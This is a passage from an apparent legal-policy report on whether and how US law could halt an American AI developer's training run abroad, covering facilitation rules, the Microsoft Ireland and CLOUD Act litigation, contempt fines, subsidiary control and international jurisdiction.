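Two other parts of the rule would suit a halt order much better. BIS can notify an American individually that he needs a license, and it can do so orally if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days, so an official could in principle telephone an engineer in Abu Dhabi. The rule's older provisions on weapons also define "support" to include any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help. In May 2025 BIS warned that Americans might need a license to support the training of AI models for companies from China or other embargoed countries, if they knew the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That warning wouldn't cover an American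 company's own commercial model, but officials evidently already think an individual American can "support" training.

### Four people and one training run

Suppose a halt order bans US persons from training models above a certain size, and has a facilitation clause but no ownership clause. The Delaware company's Gulf subsidiary could then continue the run, provided it had no American help.

An American engineer in the data hall breaks the order as soon as he restarts a crashed job, even if the subsidiary pays his salary. US agents can't arrest him in Abu Dhabi, and the United States has no extradition treaty with the Emirates. But prosecutors could still charge him, and the State Department could refuse to renew his passport because of the arrest warrant. A court could also seize his property in the United States, as one did with Harry Blackmer's. He could stay in the Gulf for years, but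 he would risk arrest if he changed planes in a country that extradites to the United States.

An engineer who works on the training run from California is in the weakest position of the four. His work takes place in the United States, so he can't invoke the presumption against extraterritoriality, whatever his nationality. An Indian engineer on a work visa could fly to Abu Dhabi and lawfully continue there, but the Delaware company could not send him, because that would be facilitation. He would have to resign and get a job with the subsidiary on his own.

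The subsidiary's chief executive, also an American, has perhaps the most awkward choice. She can't approve the electricity contract or the order for replacement chips, and she can't delegate her powers to an Emirati deputy so that he can approve them, because the rules forbid that change of procedures. She can resign, or she can stay and refuse to sign. If the company's own rules require her approval, her refusal stops the payments until the board replaces her, so the government has a good reason to write to her first. American directors who voted to replace her with someone more cooperative would also be taking a risk.

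A foreign colleague who works only with other foreigners would not break the order. He could be prosecuted if he drew Americans in, since section 1705 also covers people who conspire with a violator or cause a violation. In 2022 US prosecutors charged Christopher Emms of Britain and Alejandro Cao de Benós of Spain, who had allegedly worked with Griffith on the Pyongyang conference. Saudi Arabia detained Emms at the US's request but eventually let him leave, and a Spanish court refused to extradite Cao de Benós.

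Morocco detained Kassim Tajideen, a Lebanese businessman on OFAC's terrorism sanctions list, in 2017 and sent him to the United States to face IEEPA charges, according to midpage's *United States v. Tajideen* (2018). He later pleaded guilty to a related conspiracy and received a five-year sentence. So a colleague in Abu Dhabi who messages a friend in California for help with a software bug would be taking a real but modest risk, which would depend mostly on where he traveled and how much his own government cared.

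### Could the run continue without the Americans?

A training run could probably continue for a while without its US staff, if it was running smoothly when they left. Large clusters break down often, but software handles most of the failures. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and said that only three incidents needed significant manual work. A few competent technicians might keep such a job running from one saved copy of the weights to the next.

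The harder problems are with the model itself. Training can become unstable, and engineers then have to decide whether to go back to an earlier copy, change the settings or remove bad data. People who didn't design the run would make worse decisions, and some of the know-how may be held only by engineers who have just logged out. A model also usually needs further training after the main run before anyone would want to use it, and that stage depends more on a few experienced people.

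American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a halt order binds them only while they are in the United States. If all twenty engineers at a foreign site were British or Indian, the order would not bind any of them as individuals. An American company could even staff a Gulf site this way before any order existed, and no facilitation clause would then apply to the hiring.

China's experience is only a limited guide here. Chinese chip companies survived the loss of their American staff. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, produced the 7-nanometer processor in a phone that Huawei released in August 2023, less than a year after the restrictions began. But SMIC already had the machines and most of the method, and the US government was restricting equipment at the same time, so nobody can say how much losing the Americans mattered. A chip factory is also built to run for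 decades with a large local workforce, while a training run lasts weeks or months and may depend on a team small enough to fit in one room. Losing half of that team in a day could do more damage than the Chinese case suggests.

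## What did the Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act settle?

The Microsoft Ireland case never produced a final ruling, because Congress changed the law while the Supreme Court was considering it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) made American warrants cover customer data that an email or cloud company stores abroad. The Act doesn't let the government stop a company from doing anything. But the litigation is the closest American courts have come to deciding where a company acts when its staff in the United States operate a computer in another country, and the answer could decide a challenge to an order to halt training abroad.

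### Emails in Dublin

On December 4, 2013, James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for an email account that investigators had linked to drug trafficking. The government served it on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States. The emails were in its Irish subsidiary's data center in Dublin, because Microsoft's system chose storage sites by the country customers gave when signing up. Microsoft's staff could copy the emails from the United States, but the company asked Francis to cancel the part of the warrant covering them.

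The government obtained the warrant under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what email and cloud companies may disclose about their customers and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. For recent emails, investigators need a warrant based on probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. As passed in 1986, the act had no provision on emails stored abroad.

Francis ruled against Microsoft in 2014. He treated the warrant as a hybrid. Investigators have to meet the standard for a search warrant, but the company then has to hand over whatever it controls, as it would under a subpoena. He didn't think he was applying the law abroad, because his order required Microsoft to act only in the United States. The order didn't send American agents to Ireland, require any Microsoft employee to be there, or criminalize anything that happened there. Chief Judge Loretta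 Preska upheld his ruling that July, and Microsoft agreed to a finding of contempt so that it could appeal.

### Privacy or disclosure

The government conceded on appeal that the 1986 act doesn't apply abroad, so the court had to decide whether the conduct relevant to the act's focus would take place in the United States. In July 2016 a three-judge panel ruled for Microsoft.

In the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), Judge Susan Carney reasoned that the Stored Communications Act focuses on the privacy of customers' communications, and that a company invades this privacy where it collects the emails for the government. Since the emails were in Dublin, the invasion would happen there, even if an employee retrieved them from Redmond.

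Carney relied partly on the word "warrant", which traditionally means permission to search a particular place within the country. The government compared the warrant to a subpoena, which requires people to produce documents wherever they keep them. Carney replied that Marc Rich, the leading subpoena case, concerned a company's own records, while Microsoft was only storing a customer's emails.

The weakest part of the opinion is its inference that, because the statute focuses on privacy, the relevant conduct would occur in Dublin, where the emails were stored. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, doubted that the court had really explained this step. Judge Gerard Lynch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that privacy has "no obvious territorial locus" and that Congress should modernize the law.

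### The four dissenters

In *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017), the Second Circuit's judges split 4–4 on whether to rehear the case as a full court, which left the panel's ruling in place. Each of the four judges who wanted to rehear it wrote a dissent and joined the other three dissents.

Judge José Cabranes argued from the text of the 1986 act. The act bars outsiders from breaking into stored emails but exempts the provider, which may open and move files on its own system. The provider may not, however, disclose the emails without permission. Cabranes concluded that even if the act is about privacy, the conduct it regulates is disclosure, and Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States.

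Judge Reena Raggi distinguished warrants directed at places from warrants directed at people. Police carry out an ordinary search warrant at an address, which has to be in the United States. Investigators enforce a warrant like the one in this case against a company, and Microsoft was in the United States. She noted that Microsoft could have moved the emails out of Ireland at any time without asking its customer or the Irish authorities. She added that, under the panel's reasoning, if Microsoft had stored the September 11 hijackers' emails to one another overseas, no court could have ordered it to disclose them the day before the attacks.

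Judge Dennis Jacobs had less patience with the inquiry. He wrote that privacy "lacks location, let alone nationality". Microsoft had only to "touch some keys in Redmond" to get the emails, which he thought should be enough. Judge Christopher Droney thought the courts should enforce such warrants and leave any change in the law to Congress. He limited his view to American providers and said that a foreign company's customers would raise a quite different problem.

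Carney answered with a hypothetical case in which an American warrant orders the US branch of an Irish email company to hand over an Irish citizen's emails, stored in Ireland, in breach of Irish law. If only the place of disclosure matters, she wrote, even this would count as a purely domestic use of American law. She also warned that other governments could claim the same power over Americans' emails. Cabranes replied that a judge would still need probable cause linking the emails to crime in the United States.

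Cabranes's argument holds up better than Carney's after Abitron, which made the location of the relevant conduct decisive. Cabranes had criticized the panel for getting that location wrong. If a court considered the Dublin warrant today under the 1986 text alone, the government would probably win.

### Google's moving files

Other courts were already siding with the dissenters. In 2016, two magistrate judges in Pennsylvania had issued warrants for the Google accounts of American suspects in crimes against American victims, but Google produced only the files it could confirm were in the United States.

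Google's network automatically moved files between data centers in different countries and sometimes stored pieces of one file in several places. A file could change countries between the day investigators asked for a warrant and the day they served it. Only employees in the United States were allowed to retrieve customers' messages for the authorities. Rueter (2017), in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google*, ordered the company to produce everything investigators had requested. He noted that Google had routinely complied with such warrants before the Microsoft decision.

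Sánchez (2017) upheld the order that August in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*. He wrote that the outcome depended on where the provider was located and where it would disclose the data. He also noted that every magistrate judge and district court that had considered the Second Circuit's analysis had rejected it.

A training run is easier to locate than Google's files because its chips have to work together and usually sit in one building. Its saved weights, though, could be moved as easily as those files.

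### Congress acts before the Court

The Supreme Court heard the case on February 27, 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, the question was whether an American email provider must disclose, in the United States, material that it controls but has decided to store abroad. Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor asked whether the Court should leave the problem to Congress, which already had a bill before it.

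Congress passed the CLOUD Act 24 days later, as part of a large spending bill. Its key sentence, now in *18 U.S.C. § 2713* (PolicyRisk), requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are "within or outside of the United States". Swire's *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) describes control as the factor that replaced location.

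Investigators then got a new warrant for the same emails. The Department of Justice (2018) told the Supreme Court that Microsoft's only objection had disappeared, and Microsoft agreed that the dispute was over. The Supreme Court's unsigned opinion of April 17, *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), dismissed the case as moot and vacated the Second Circuit's judgment. Carney's opinion therefore binds no court, though lawyers can still cite its reasoning.

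### Objecting to a warrant

The CLOUD Act gives a provider a new way to object when a warrant conflicts with another country's law, which the law firm Shearman describes as a response to the earlier complaints about warrants for data abroad. The procedure, in section 2703(h), is narrow. The provider has 14 days to ask a court to modify or quash the order, and it must reasonably believe two things:

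- The customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States.
- Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act and gives providers a similar right to object under its own law. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Even then, the judge may cancel the order only if the disclosure would break the foreign law and the interests of justice require cancelling it. The judge weighs factors such as the importance of the data to the investigation, the penalties the provider faces abroad and the customer's ties to the United States.

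Before 2018, American law generally stopped an American email company from giving a customer's messages directly to British police, who had to send a request through the Justice Department under a treaty. Besides letting providers object, the agreements let the police order the messages from the company itself in cases of serious crime, as long as they don't target Americans or people in the United States. The attorney general has to certify that the partner country's law protects privacy adequately, and Congress has 180 days to object.

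Ireland has no such agreement, so if Microsoft received the Dublin warrant today, it couldn't use the new procedure. It could only ask the court to weigh Ireland's interests under the older judge-made rules on comity, or respect for other countries' laws, which the CLOUD Act leaves in place.

### Europe's objections

Ireland had told the Second Circuit that it would consider a request for the emails under its treaty with the United States as quickly as possible. Many Europeans thought American investigators should use such treaties to get data from Europe. In July 2019 the EU's two main data protection bodies concluded that a CLOUD Act warrant alone would not normally make it lawful to transfer personal data from the EU. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order can be recognized only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.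 A company that obeys an American warrant anyway could face a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

The EU doesn't object to the principle of control as such. In 2023 it adopted a regulation that lets its own investigators order data from companies offering services in the EU, wherever the companies store it. The EU and Washington began negotiating an agreement in 2019 but had not reached one when Microsoft testified in Paris in June 2025.

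A French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, under oath. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the questions concerned data Microsoft holds for UGAP, which buys for French schools and town halls. Carniaux could not guarantee that the company would never pass the data to the US government. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that he and his colleague Pierre Lagarde, who also testified, repeated Microsoft's promise to challenge American demands for European data. Carniaux's admission was unsurprising, since the statute had been clear on this point for seven years.

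Microsoft has responded by offering European customers a "sovereign" cloud. By the company's description, as summarized in BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, European staff control operations and access, and customers control the encryption. BornCity doubts that any of this would prevent US authorities from obtaining data under the CLOUD Act.

A Gulf government worried about US data demands or halt orders could ask for something similar at an AI data center. If only local staff could operate the cluster, an American parent company would find it harder to hand over data or obey a halt order.

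### What a halt order could borrow

Congress could copy the CLOUD Act's method, which places the duty on a company that American courts can punish and defines the duty by what that company controls. A halt statute on this model might require American developers to stop any training run they control, "regardless of whether it is located within or outside of the United States". That would cover the branch site and almost certainly the subsidiary site. At a leased site, the tenant would have to end its own job, but the statute would put no duty on the landlord.

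The CLOUD Act's quick passage gives limited reassurance that Congress could act in time to halt a training run. Congress passed it 24 days after the Supreme Court argument, but more than four years after the first warrant. Large technology companies also supported the bill, because they were tired of choosing between American warrants and foreign law. AI developers would have no such reason to support a power to shut down their training runs. A three-month run could also end before Congress held a hearing, so Congress would probably have to pass a halt statute in advance.

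Neither the DPA nor IEEPA contains a phrase like the one in section 2713, so a company could cite the CLOUD Act as proof that Congress uses explicit words when it wants a duty to apply abroad. This argument would slightly strengthen the already strong case against using the DPA abroad. It would be weaker under IEEPA, which expressly concerns foreign property.

Because the Supreme Court never ruled, government lawyers could still use the dissents to argue that engineers in California who train a model on chips in the Gulf are doing the training in California. Jacobs's approach would help them most. If retrieving emails from Dublin by pressing keys in Redmond counts as acting in the United States, then training a model in Abu Dhabi by pressing keys in California might too. The other dissents would help less, because they relied on Microsoft giving the emails to the government in the United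 States. A training run may involve nothing comparable there until the company brings the finished weights into the country. Under Carney's approach, the government would lose because the company would be acting where the machines are.

Francis's reasons for treating the warrant as domestic also apply only partly to a halt order. The engineers could cancel the job from California, so the order might not require anyone to act at the site, and no American agents would have to go there. But the order would forbid conduct in another country, which his warrant did not do. A judge would also have more reason to worry about the host state's interests, because stopping a run would leave machines idle and perhaps break contracts there, whereas copying the emails would have left the originals on the Dublin server.

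### Could investigators get the training logs?

Officials who suspected a company of ignoring a halt order would want its training logs, which record when a run started, how much computing it used, when the software saved the weights and who gave the commands. Whether the CLOUD Act would help them get those logs depends mostly on who runs the cluster.

The CLOUD Act doesn't help investigators if the Delaware company runs its own cluster at a branch site. The 1986 act covers email and messaging services, as well as companies that offer storage or processing "to the public", and the CLOUD Act inherits that limit. A developer might be a provider for people who use its chatbot, but it isn't one for its own engineering records. Investigators could use an ordinary grand jury subpoena for those. Even Carney's 2016 opinion would support this, because the records would be the company's own, like those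 in Marc Rich.

The CLOUD Act is much more useful to investigators if the developer rents the cluster from an American cloud provider that operates it in the Gulf. The developer's logs are then customer data in the provider's control. Investigators could serve a warrant on the provider in the United States and ask the judge to bar it from telling the developer. The provider couldn't use the new procedure to object, because the customer is American and because no Gulf state had an executive agreement as of mid-2025. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should go directly to a business customer when practical, but they would be unlikely to do so if they expected the customer to destroy evidence.

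The warrant still requires probable cause of a crime. Training a large model is legal, so investigators couldn't use the CLOUD Act to look for dangerous runs before a halt order existed. Once an order under IEEPA was in force, a willful violation would be a felony, and investigators could seek the logs as evidence.

Encryption could defeat the warrant, since the provider might be able to hand over only files that no one but the customer can read. But the provider also keeps its own records of the customer's use, which investigators can get with a court order on a weaker showing than probable cause. Those records could be almost as revealing as the files' contents. If the bills showed 20,000 chips in constant use for 60 days, and each chip averaged an assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be just over 10²⁶ operations. That would be good evidence that the customer had the capacity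 for a very large run, though it wouldn't prove that the chips were training a model.

Investigators could also tell the provider to preserve the data it has, normally for 90 days and for another 90 if they ask again. That might save a copy of the weights as evidence while the training run continued.

At a subsidiary site, the cluster would usually serve only the parent, so it wouldn't be a public service, and investigators would have to subpoena the parent. A foreign landlord that rents chips to anyone who pays probably is a provider under the act. But the CLOUD Act didn't widen American courts' jurisdiction over foreign companies, so a landlord with no business in the United States could ignore the warrant. If it had a sales office in New York, it would be much like the Irish company in Carney's hypothetical. The CLOUD Act would now require it to produce the logs, and it would have to ask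 the judge to take Emirati law into account.

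## Could the order be addressed to the American parent?

A president who doubted that IEEPA binds foreign subsidiaries could instead order the Delaware company to shut down its subsidiary's training run. If the company refused, a US court could fine it every day until it had done everything in its power to comply. That would probably stop the run at the subsidiary site, because a sole owner can replace the people in charge. Replacing them could take weeks if they resisted. At the joint-venture and leased sites, the company has much less power over the people who run the machines.

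### A command to someone in the United States

American courts have long ordered people and companies under their jurisdiction to act, or stop acting, in other countries. In the Salton Sea Cases (1909), an American irrigation company had diverted the Colorado River through a canal in Mexico, which it held partly through a Mexican company it owned. The escaping water flooded a salt works in California. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the American company, even though it could comply only by changing what it did in Mexico.

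If a rule binds the subsidiary, the subsidiary breaks American law by continuing the run, but the government first has to persuade a court that IEEPA covers a foreign company. An order that binds only the parent lets the subsidiary continue without breaking American law, and the court asks whether the parent obeyed. Most of what the parent would have to do, such as signing a shareholder's resolution or withholding money, happens in California, so the presumption against extraterritoriality is a much smaller obstacle.

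An order to the American parent still needs a statute that authorizes it, so addressing the parent doesn't make an order under the DPA valid. IEEPA lets the president "direct and compel" the exercise of "any right, power, or privilege" over property in which a foreign national has an interest. Government lawyers would argue that the parent's shareholder votes are such a power, because they determine what the foreign subsidiary does with its chips. The parent would answer that it alone owns the shares, so no foreign national has an interest in them. The government has the better argument, but courts do not seem to have ruled on it.

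### Daily fines

A company that disobeys a court order is in contempt. In civil contempt, the judge usually imposes a fine that grows each day until the company complies. The leading examples involve documents.

In March 1983 prosecutors investigating drug money and tax crimes served a subpoena on the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records from its branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank replied that local secrecy laws forbade disclosure, and a Cayman court ordered it not to produce the records. In October an American judge fined it $25,000 a day.

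The fines began on November 14, after a short stay. Three days later the Cayman governor authorized disclosure. The bank then sent an inspector to the Bahamas, where the inspector found most of the missing records in an unlabeled box. By the time the bank produced the last of them in January 1984, it owed $1,825,000 in fines. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the whole amount in *In re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984). Nearly all of it was for Bahamian records that the bank had been free to hand over since November 11.

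Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader, had no American office, but two of its directors lived in the United States and its wholly owned subsidiary did business in New York. In *In the Matter of a Grand Jury Subpoena Directed to Marc Rich* (1983), the Second Circuit found these connections sufficient to enforce the subpoena and ruled that "the test for the production of documents is control, not location".

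In another New York case, the target was a parent company. According to Proskauer's *Third-Party Bank Remains Caught Between an Order Compelling Production and Malaysian Law* (2010), a magistrate judge recommended holding the "U.S. Parent" in contempt for not producing bank records, despite its objection that Malaysian law forbade disclosure. He suggested a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 a day.

Judges can set the daily fine for defying an order to suit the company. The court in Marc Rich justified its rate of $50,000 a day by the company's size and the value of its transactions. That rate would hardly trouble an AI developer, since defying an order for 90 days would cost $4.5 million, about 1 percent of a $400 million training run. In the government's antitrust case against IBM, the judge chose a higher rate, $150,000 a day, or roughly $1 million in today's money. IBM argued that so large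 a fine had to be a criminal penalty, but in *International Business Machines Corporation v. United States* (1973) an appeals court held that it was a civil sanction, which the company could not yet appeal. Judges can also jail people for defying orders. In 1968 an appeals court upheld a 60-day sentence for an American bank officer, along with a fine of $2,000 a day for the bank, over records in Germany.

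The wording of the injunction affects how quickly a judge can punish a violation. In United Mine Workers v. Bagwell (1994), a Virginia judge fined a union $52 million for breaking a complicated injunction during a strike. The Supreme Court held that the fines were criminal penalties, which required a jury trial. Government lawyers would therefore do better to request specific acts by specific dates ("revoke these passwords today, replace the board by Friday") than a general ban on helping the training run.

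### What a parent answers for

The U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998) is the usual starting point on a parent's responsibility for its subsidiary. The government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its subsidiary, Ott, had run. The trial judge held CPC liable largely because it had chosen Ott's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC officials. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, holding that a parent isn't liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary, unless someone has misused the corporate form, most obviously for fraud. If Congress wants a different rule, it has to write that rule directly into the statute, as it did for penalties under the Iran sanctions.

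The justices also recognized that a parent is liable for what it does itself. If CPC had managed the plant's handling of waste, it would itself have been an operator of the plant. People who serve both companies normally count as acting for the subsidiary when they do the subsidiary's work. But there was evidence that a CPC official with no post at Ott had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's pollution, so the justices sent the case back.

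By analogy, an order that forbade the Delaware company to train the model would cover training at the subsidiary's site if engineers in California directed the run. Approving the subsidiary's budget and appointing its directors would be ordinary supervision and probably wouldn't count as training. If the company moved the run to a new subsidiary after receiving the order, a judge might well treat that as misuse of the corporate form.

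The president could order the American parent to use its powers as an owner to stop the training. That wouldn't conflict with Bestfoods, because a parent that refused to vote its shares would be punished for its own refusal.

### Replacing a board that refuses

If everyone at the subsidiary cooperates, the run ends within minutes. If the local managers refuse, the parent has to work through the company's legal structure. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

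| What the parent does | Likely delay | How the run could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the job and revokes passwords from California | Minutes to hours | Local engineers restart it from a saved copy of the weights |
| Tells the subsidiary's managers to stop | A day | The managers refuse |
| Stops sending money | Weeks before it matters | The subsidiary has cash or local credit |
| Replaces the directors | A day to more than a month | The directors contest their removal |
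| Has the new directors dismiss the managers and take over the site | Days | A local court or the host government intervenes |

How quickly the parent can replace a subsidiary's directors depends mostly on the subsidiary's articles, its internal constitution. Under British company law, removing a director normally requires a shareholder meeting and 28 days' special notice. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone modeled its company law largely on Britain's, so a similar delay might apply to a subsidiary registered there. But many subsidiaries' articles let the parent appoint and remove directors by a signed letter. If the articles let it only appoint directors, it could add enough to outvote the existing ones. The subsidiary's bank and the local registry might still take some days to recognize the change.

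Directors usually owe their duties to the subsidiary, not to its parent or the US government. This gives them little reason to resist the parent's instruction to stop the run if the subsidiary is solvent and has one shareholder, since its interests are then largely those of its owner. They have a stronger reason to refuse if stopping would leave the subsidiary unable to pay its electricity supplier or its lenders, because company law often requires directors to consider creditors when insolvency is near. The parent could remove most of that objection by promising to cover the debts, though it might need a license if the halt order also blocked payments to the site. Replacement directors would have the same duties, and they might be reluctant to serve if the host government had threatened to prosecute anyone who stopped the run.

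A sensible order would set a deadline for each step and require daily reports. The judge could then see whether the parent was trying to stop the run or using its subsidiary's independence as an excuse.

### A minority stake or a lease

At the joint-venture site, the Delaware company's 40 percent stake doesn't let it replace the board. It may have a contractual veto over major decisions such as the annual budget, but vetoing next year's budget wouldn't stop a training run that this year's budget already covers. Its nominees on the board owe duties to the joint company, so they might have to abstain if their only reason for voting to stop the run was that the US government had ordered their employer to stop it.

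The Delaware company's main power is to withdraw what it supplies. It can recall its engineers, end remote access and, if the contract allows, cancel the license for its training software. None of these steps would force the fund to turn off the chips. The fund could then ask arbitrators to order the company to keep performing the contract. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file. International contracts often include a clause excusing either side from doing what sanctions forbid, and such a clause would help the company.

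At the leased site, the tenant is the one training the model, so it can obey in full by canceling its own job. It could also delete its weights from the rented disks if the contract and local law let it, or demand that the landlord delete them. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds a company, its officers, agents and employees, and anyone who knows of the injunction and acts "in active concert" with them. A landlord that secretly finished the run for the tenant would therefore be covered, although a US court might have no way to punish it. A landlord that kept a copy and trained the model for itself would not be covered, because a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930.

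### When local law forbids stopping

If the Emirates made it a crime to shut down the cluster, the Delaware company could not obey the American order without breaking Emirati law. American courts don't automatically excuse a company for disobeying in that situation, but they take the conflict seriously if the company has acted in good faith.

The strongest precedent for a company is Société Internationale v. Rogers (1958). A Swiss holding company had sued for the return of assets worth more than $100 million that the United States had seized during the Second World War. An American judge ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss federal attorney took legal custody of them first, saying that handing them over would be economic espionage and a breach of bank secrecy. The judge dismissed the suit. The Supreme Court reversed, because the company had tried to comply, had not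 colluded with the Swiss authorities and faced a real threat of prosecution. The trial court could still hold the missing evidence against the company.

Aérospatiale (1987) is more favorable to the government. After a French-built plane crashed in Iowa, two injured people demanded documents from its manufacturers. The companies cited a French blocking statute, which made it a crime to supply evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels. The Supreme Court held that such a law doesn't deprive American courts of the power to order production. The Court said judges should weigh the facts of each case, including how important the documents are, where they are and whether there is another way to get them.

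In Bank of Nova Scotia, the judges weighed similar factors and found that the American interest in stopping drug trafficking outweighed Cayman bank secrecy. These factors give mixed results for a halt order. The company is American, which favors enforcement, and the danger might be grave. But the judges stressed that the bank would hand over the records in the United States, whereas the training run would stop in the Gulf. The host state also has a stronger interest in a major industrial site on its territory than in the secrecy of a suspected drug dealer's account.

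Judges treat a company that refuses to comply with an order differently from one that is unable to. In August 1983, Marc Rich agreed to produce its records and to stop relying on Swiss law, but Swiss officials then seized documents on three occasions. In *In re Marc Rich & Co., A.G.* (1984), the Second Circuit held the company to its promise but accepted that a court can't use civil contempt against someone who is unable to obey. The company had to prove its inability "plainly and unmistakably", and the court sent the case back to find out which documents the Swiss government held. If Emirati police occupied the data hall, the Delaware company could probably meet this standard, and the training run could continue without anyone being in contempt.

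A related defense, foreign sovereign compulsion, comes mainly from antitrust law. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware excused oil companies that had refused to sell Venezuelan crude to a buyer because Venezuela had forbidden the sale. The defense requires a legal command, so encouragement from a ministry wouldn't be enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018, in a case about Chinese vitamin C exporters, that American judges should respect a foreign government's account of its own law but aren't bound by it. How far the defense applies to sanctions is doubtful. In 2001 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss charges over sales to Cuba, partly because no foreign law had required the defendants to make them. An Emirati law that required the run to continue would support the defense better than one that merely told companies to ignore American orders.

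A company that wants to use any of these arguments should ask the host government for permission to stop, and keep the correspondence. In 1977 an appeals court canceled a fine of $10,000 a day against Rio Algom, a uranium company that had asked Canada for permission to release records and been refused. A company that had quietly asked the Emirates to forbid the shutdown would get much less sympathy from a court.

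### Court time and training time

Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon shows how long a challenge to a national security order can take. On February 27, 2026, the president and the defense secretary announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. The formal decision followed on March 3. Anthropic sued within days in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

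The courts split on whether to grant quick relief. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before her. In early April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The designation gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended before the court made its final decision.

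The final rulings also differed. Lin set aside one designation on August 27 because the statute behind it requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company can "manipulate" its product without bad motives, and that Anthropic had done so by training its restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports.

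On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would grant the request, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dispute was still open almost nine months after the announcement.

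| Dispute | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California, interim ruling | Announcement to preliminary injunction | About 4 weeks |
| Truman's steel seizure, 1952 | Seizure to Supreme Court decision | 55 days |
| Anthropic in California, final ruling | Announcement to judgment | 181 days |
| Anthropic in Washington | Announcement to panel decision | 210 days |
| Bank of Nova Scotia, 1983–84 | Subpoena to last documents | 327 days |

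For a three-month training run, the interim ruling would matter most. If the company stopped and won an injunction after four weeks, it could resume from the saved weights, after its chips had sat idle or done other work for a month. If the judge refused the injunction, the company would wait more than six months for a decision at the pace of the Washington case. Courts can act faster in a crisis. The steel case went through all three levels in under two months, but the argument was simpler because the government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure.

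Delay could also help a company that refused to stop its training run. The government would ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take less than a day, and then for contempt fines. But judges sometimes suspend fines during an appeal. In 2019 three Chinese banks ignored an order to give American investigators records by March 28 in a case about North Korean sanctions. The government asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to fine each bank $50,000 a day. The judge agreed but suspended the fines until the appeal was over, according to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019). The appeals court upheld her ruling at the end of July, about four months after the deadline. If a judge suspended the Delaware company's fines in the same way, a three-month run could finish before the company owed anything. Government lawyers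 would argue against a suspension because the run could finish during the appeal, whereas a bank's records would still exist afterward.

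## Does international law let the United States command foreign subsidiaries?

Most international lawyers would say that the United States may command the Delaware company but not its Gulf subsidiary, because a company is a national of the country where it is incorporated. The US government has long held that American ownership or control can be enough to give it authority over a foreign company. If the US government sent a halt order directly to the subsidiary, the host state could protest and would probably have the better legal argument. That argument would matter to diplomats and to a company caught between two governments, but an American judge has to apply a clear act of Congress even if it breaches international law.

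### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

No general treaty settles when a state may make rules for conduct in other countries, so the answer comes from customary international law, meaning what states regularly do because they believe the law requires or allows it. American lawyers often start with the Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements don't bind courts, but judges cite them. Dodge (2018), who helped draft the fourth edition, writes in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* that a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. The table lists the usual connections.

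| Ground | What a state may regulate | Whom it might cover in the Gulf run |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct inside its borders | Engineers of any nationality working from California |
| Nationality | Its own nationals' conduct anywhere | The Delaware company, including its branch, and American engineers |
| Effects | Conduct abroad with a substantial effect at home | Possibly anyone, if the run does enough harm in the United States |
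| Protection | Conduct abroad directed against its security | Possibly anyone, if training the model counts as such conduct |
| Nationality of the victim | Some conduct abroad that harms its nationals | Probably nobody before the model has hurt someone |
| Universal jurisdiction | A few grave crimes, such as piracy and genocide | Nobody |

Two states often have valid grounds to regulate the same conduct. At the branch site, the United States could regulate the Delaware company as its national, while the Emirates could regulate the data hall as part of their territory. International law has no general rule for choosing between their commands.

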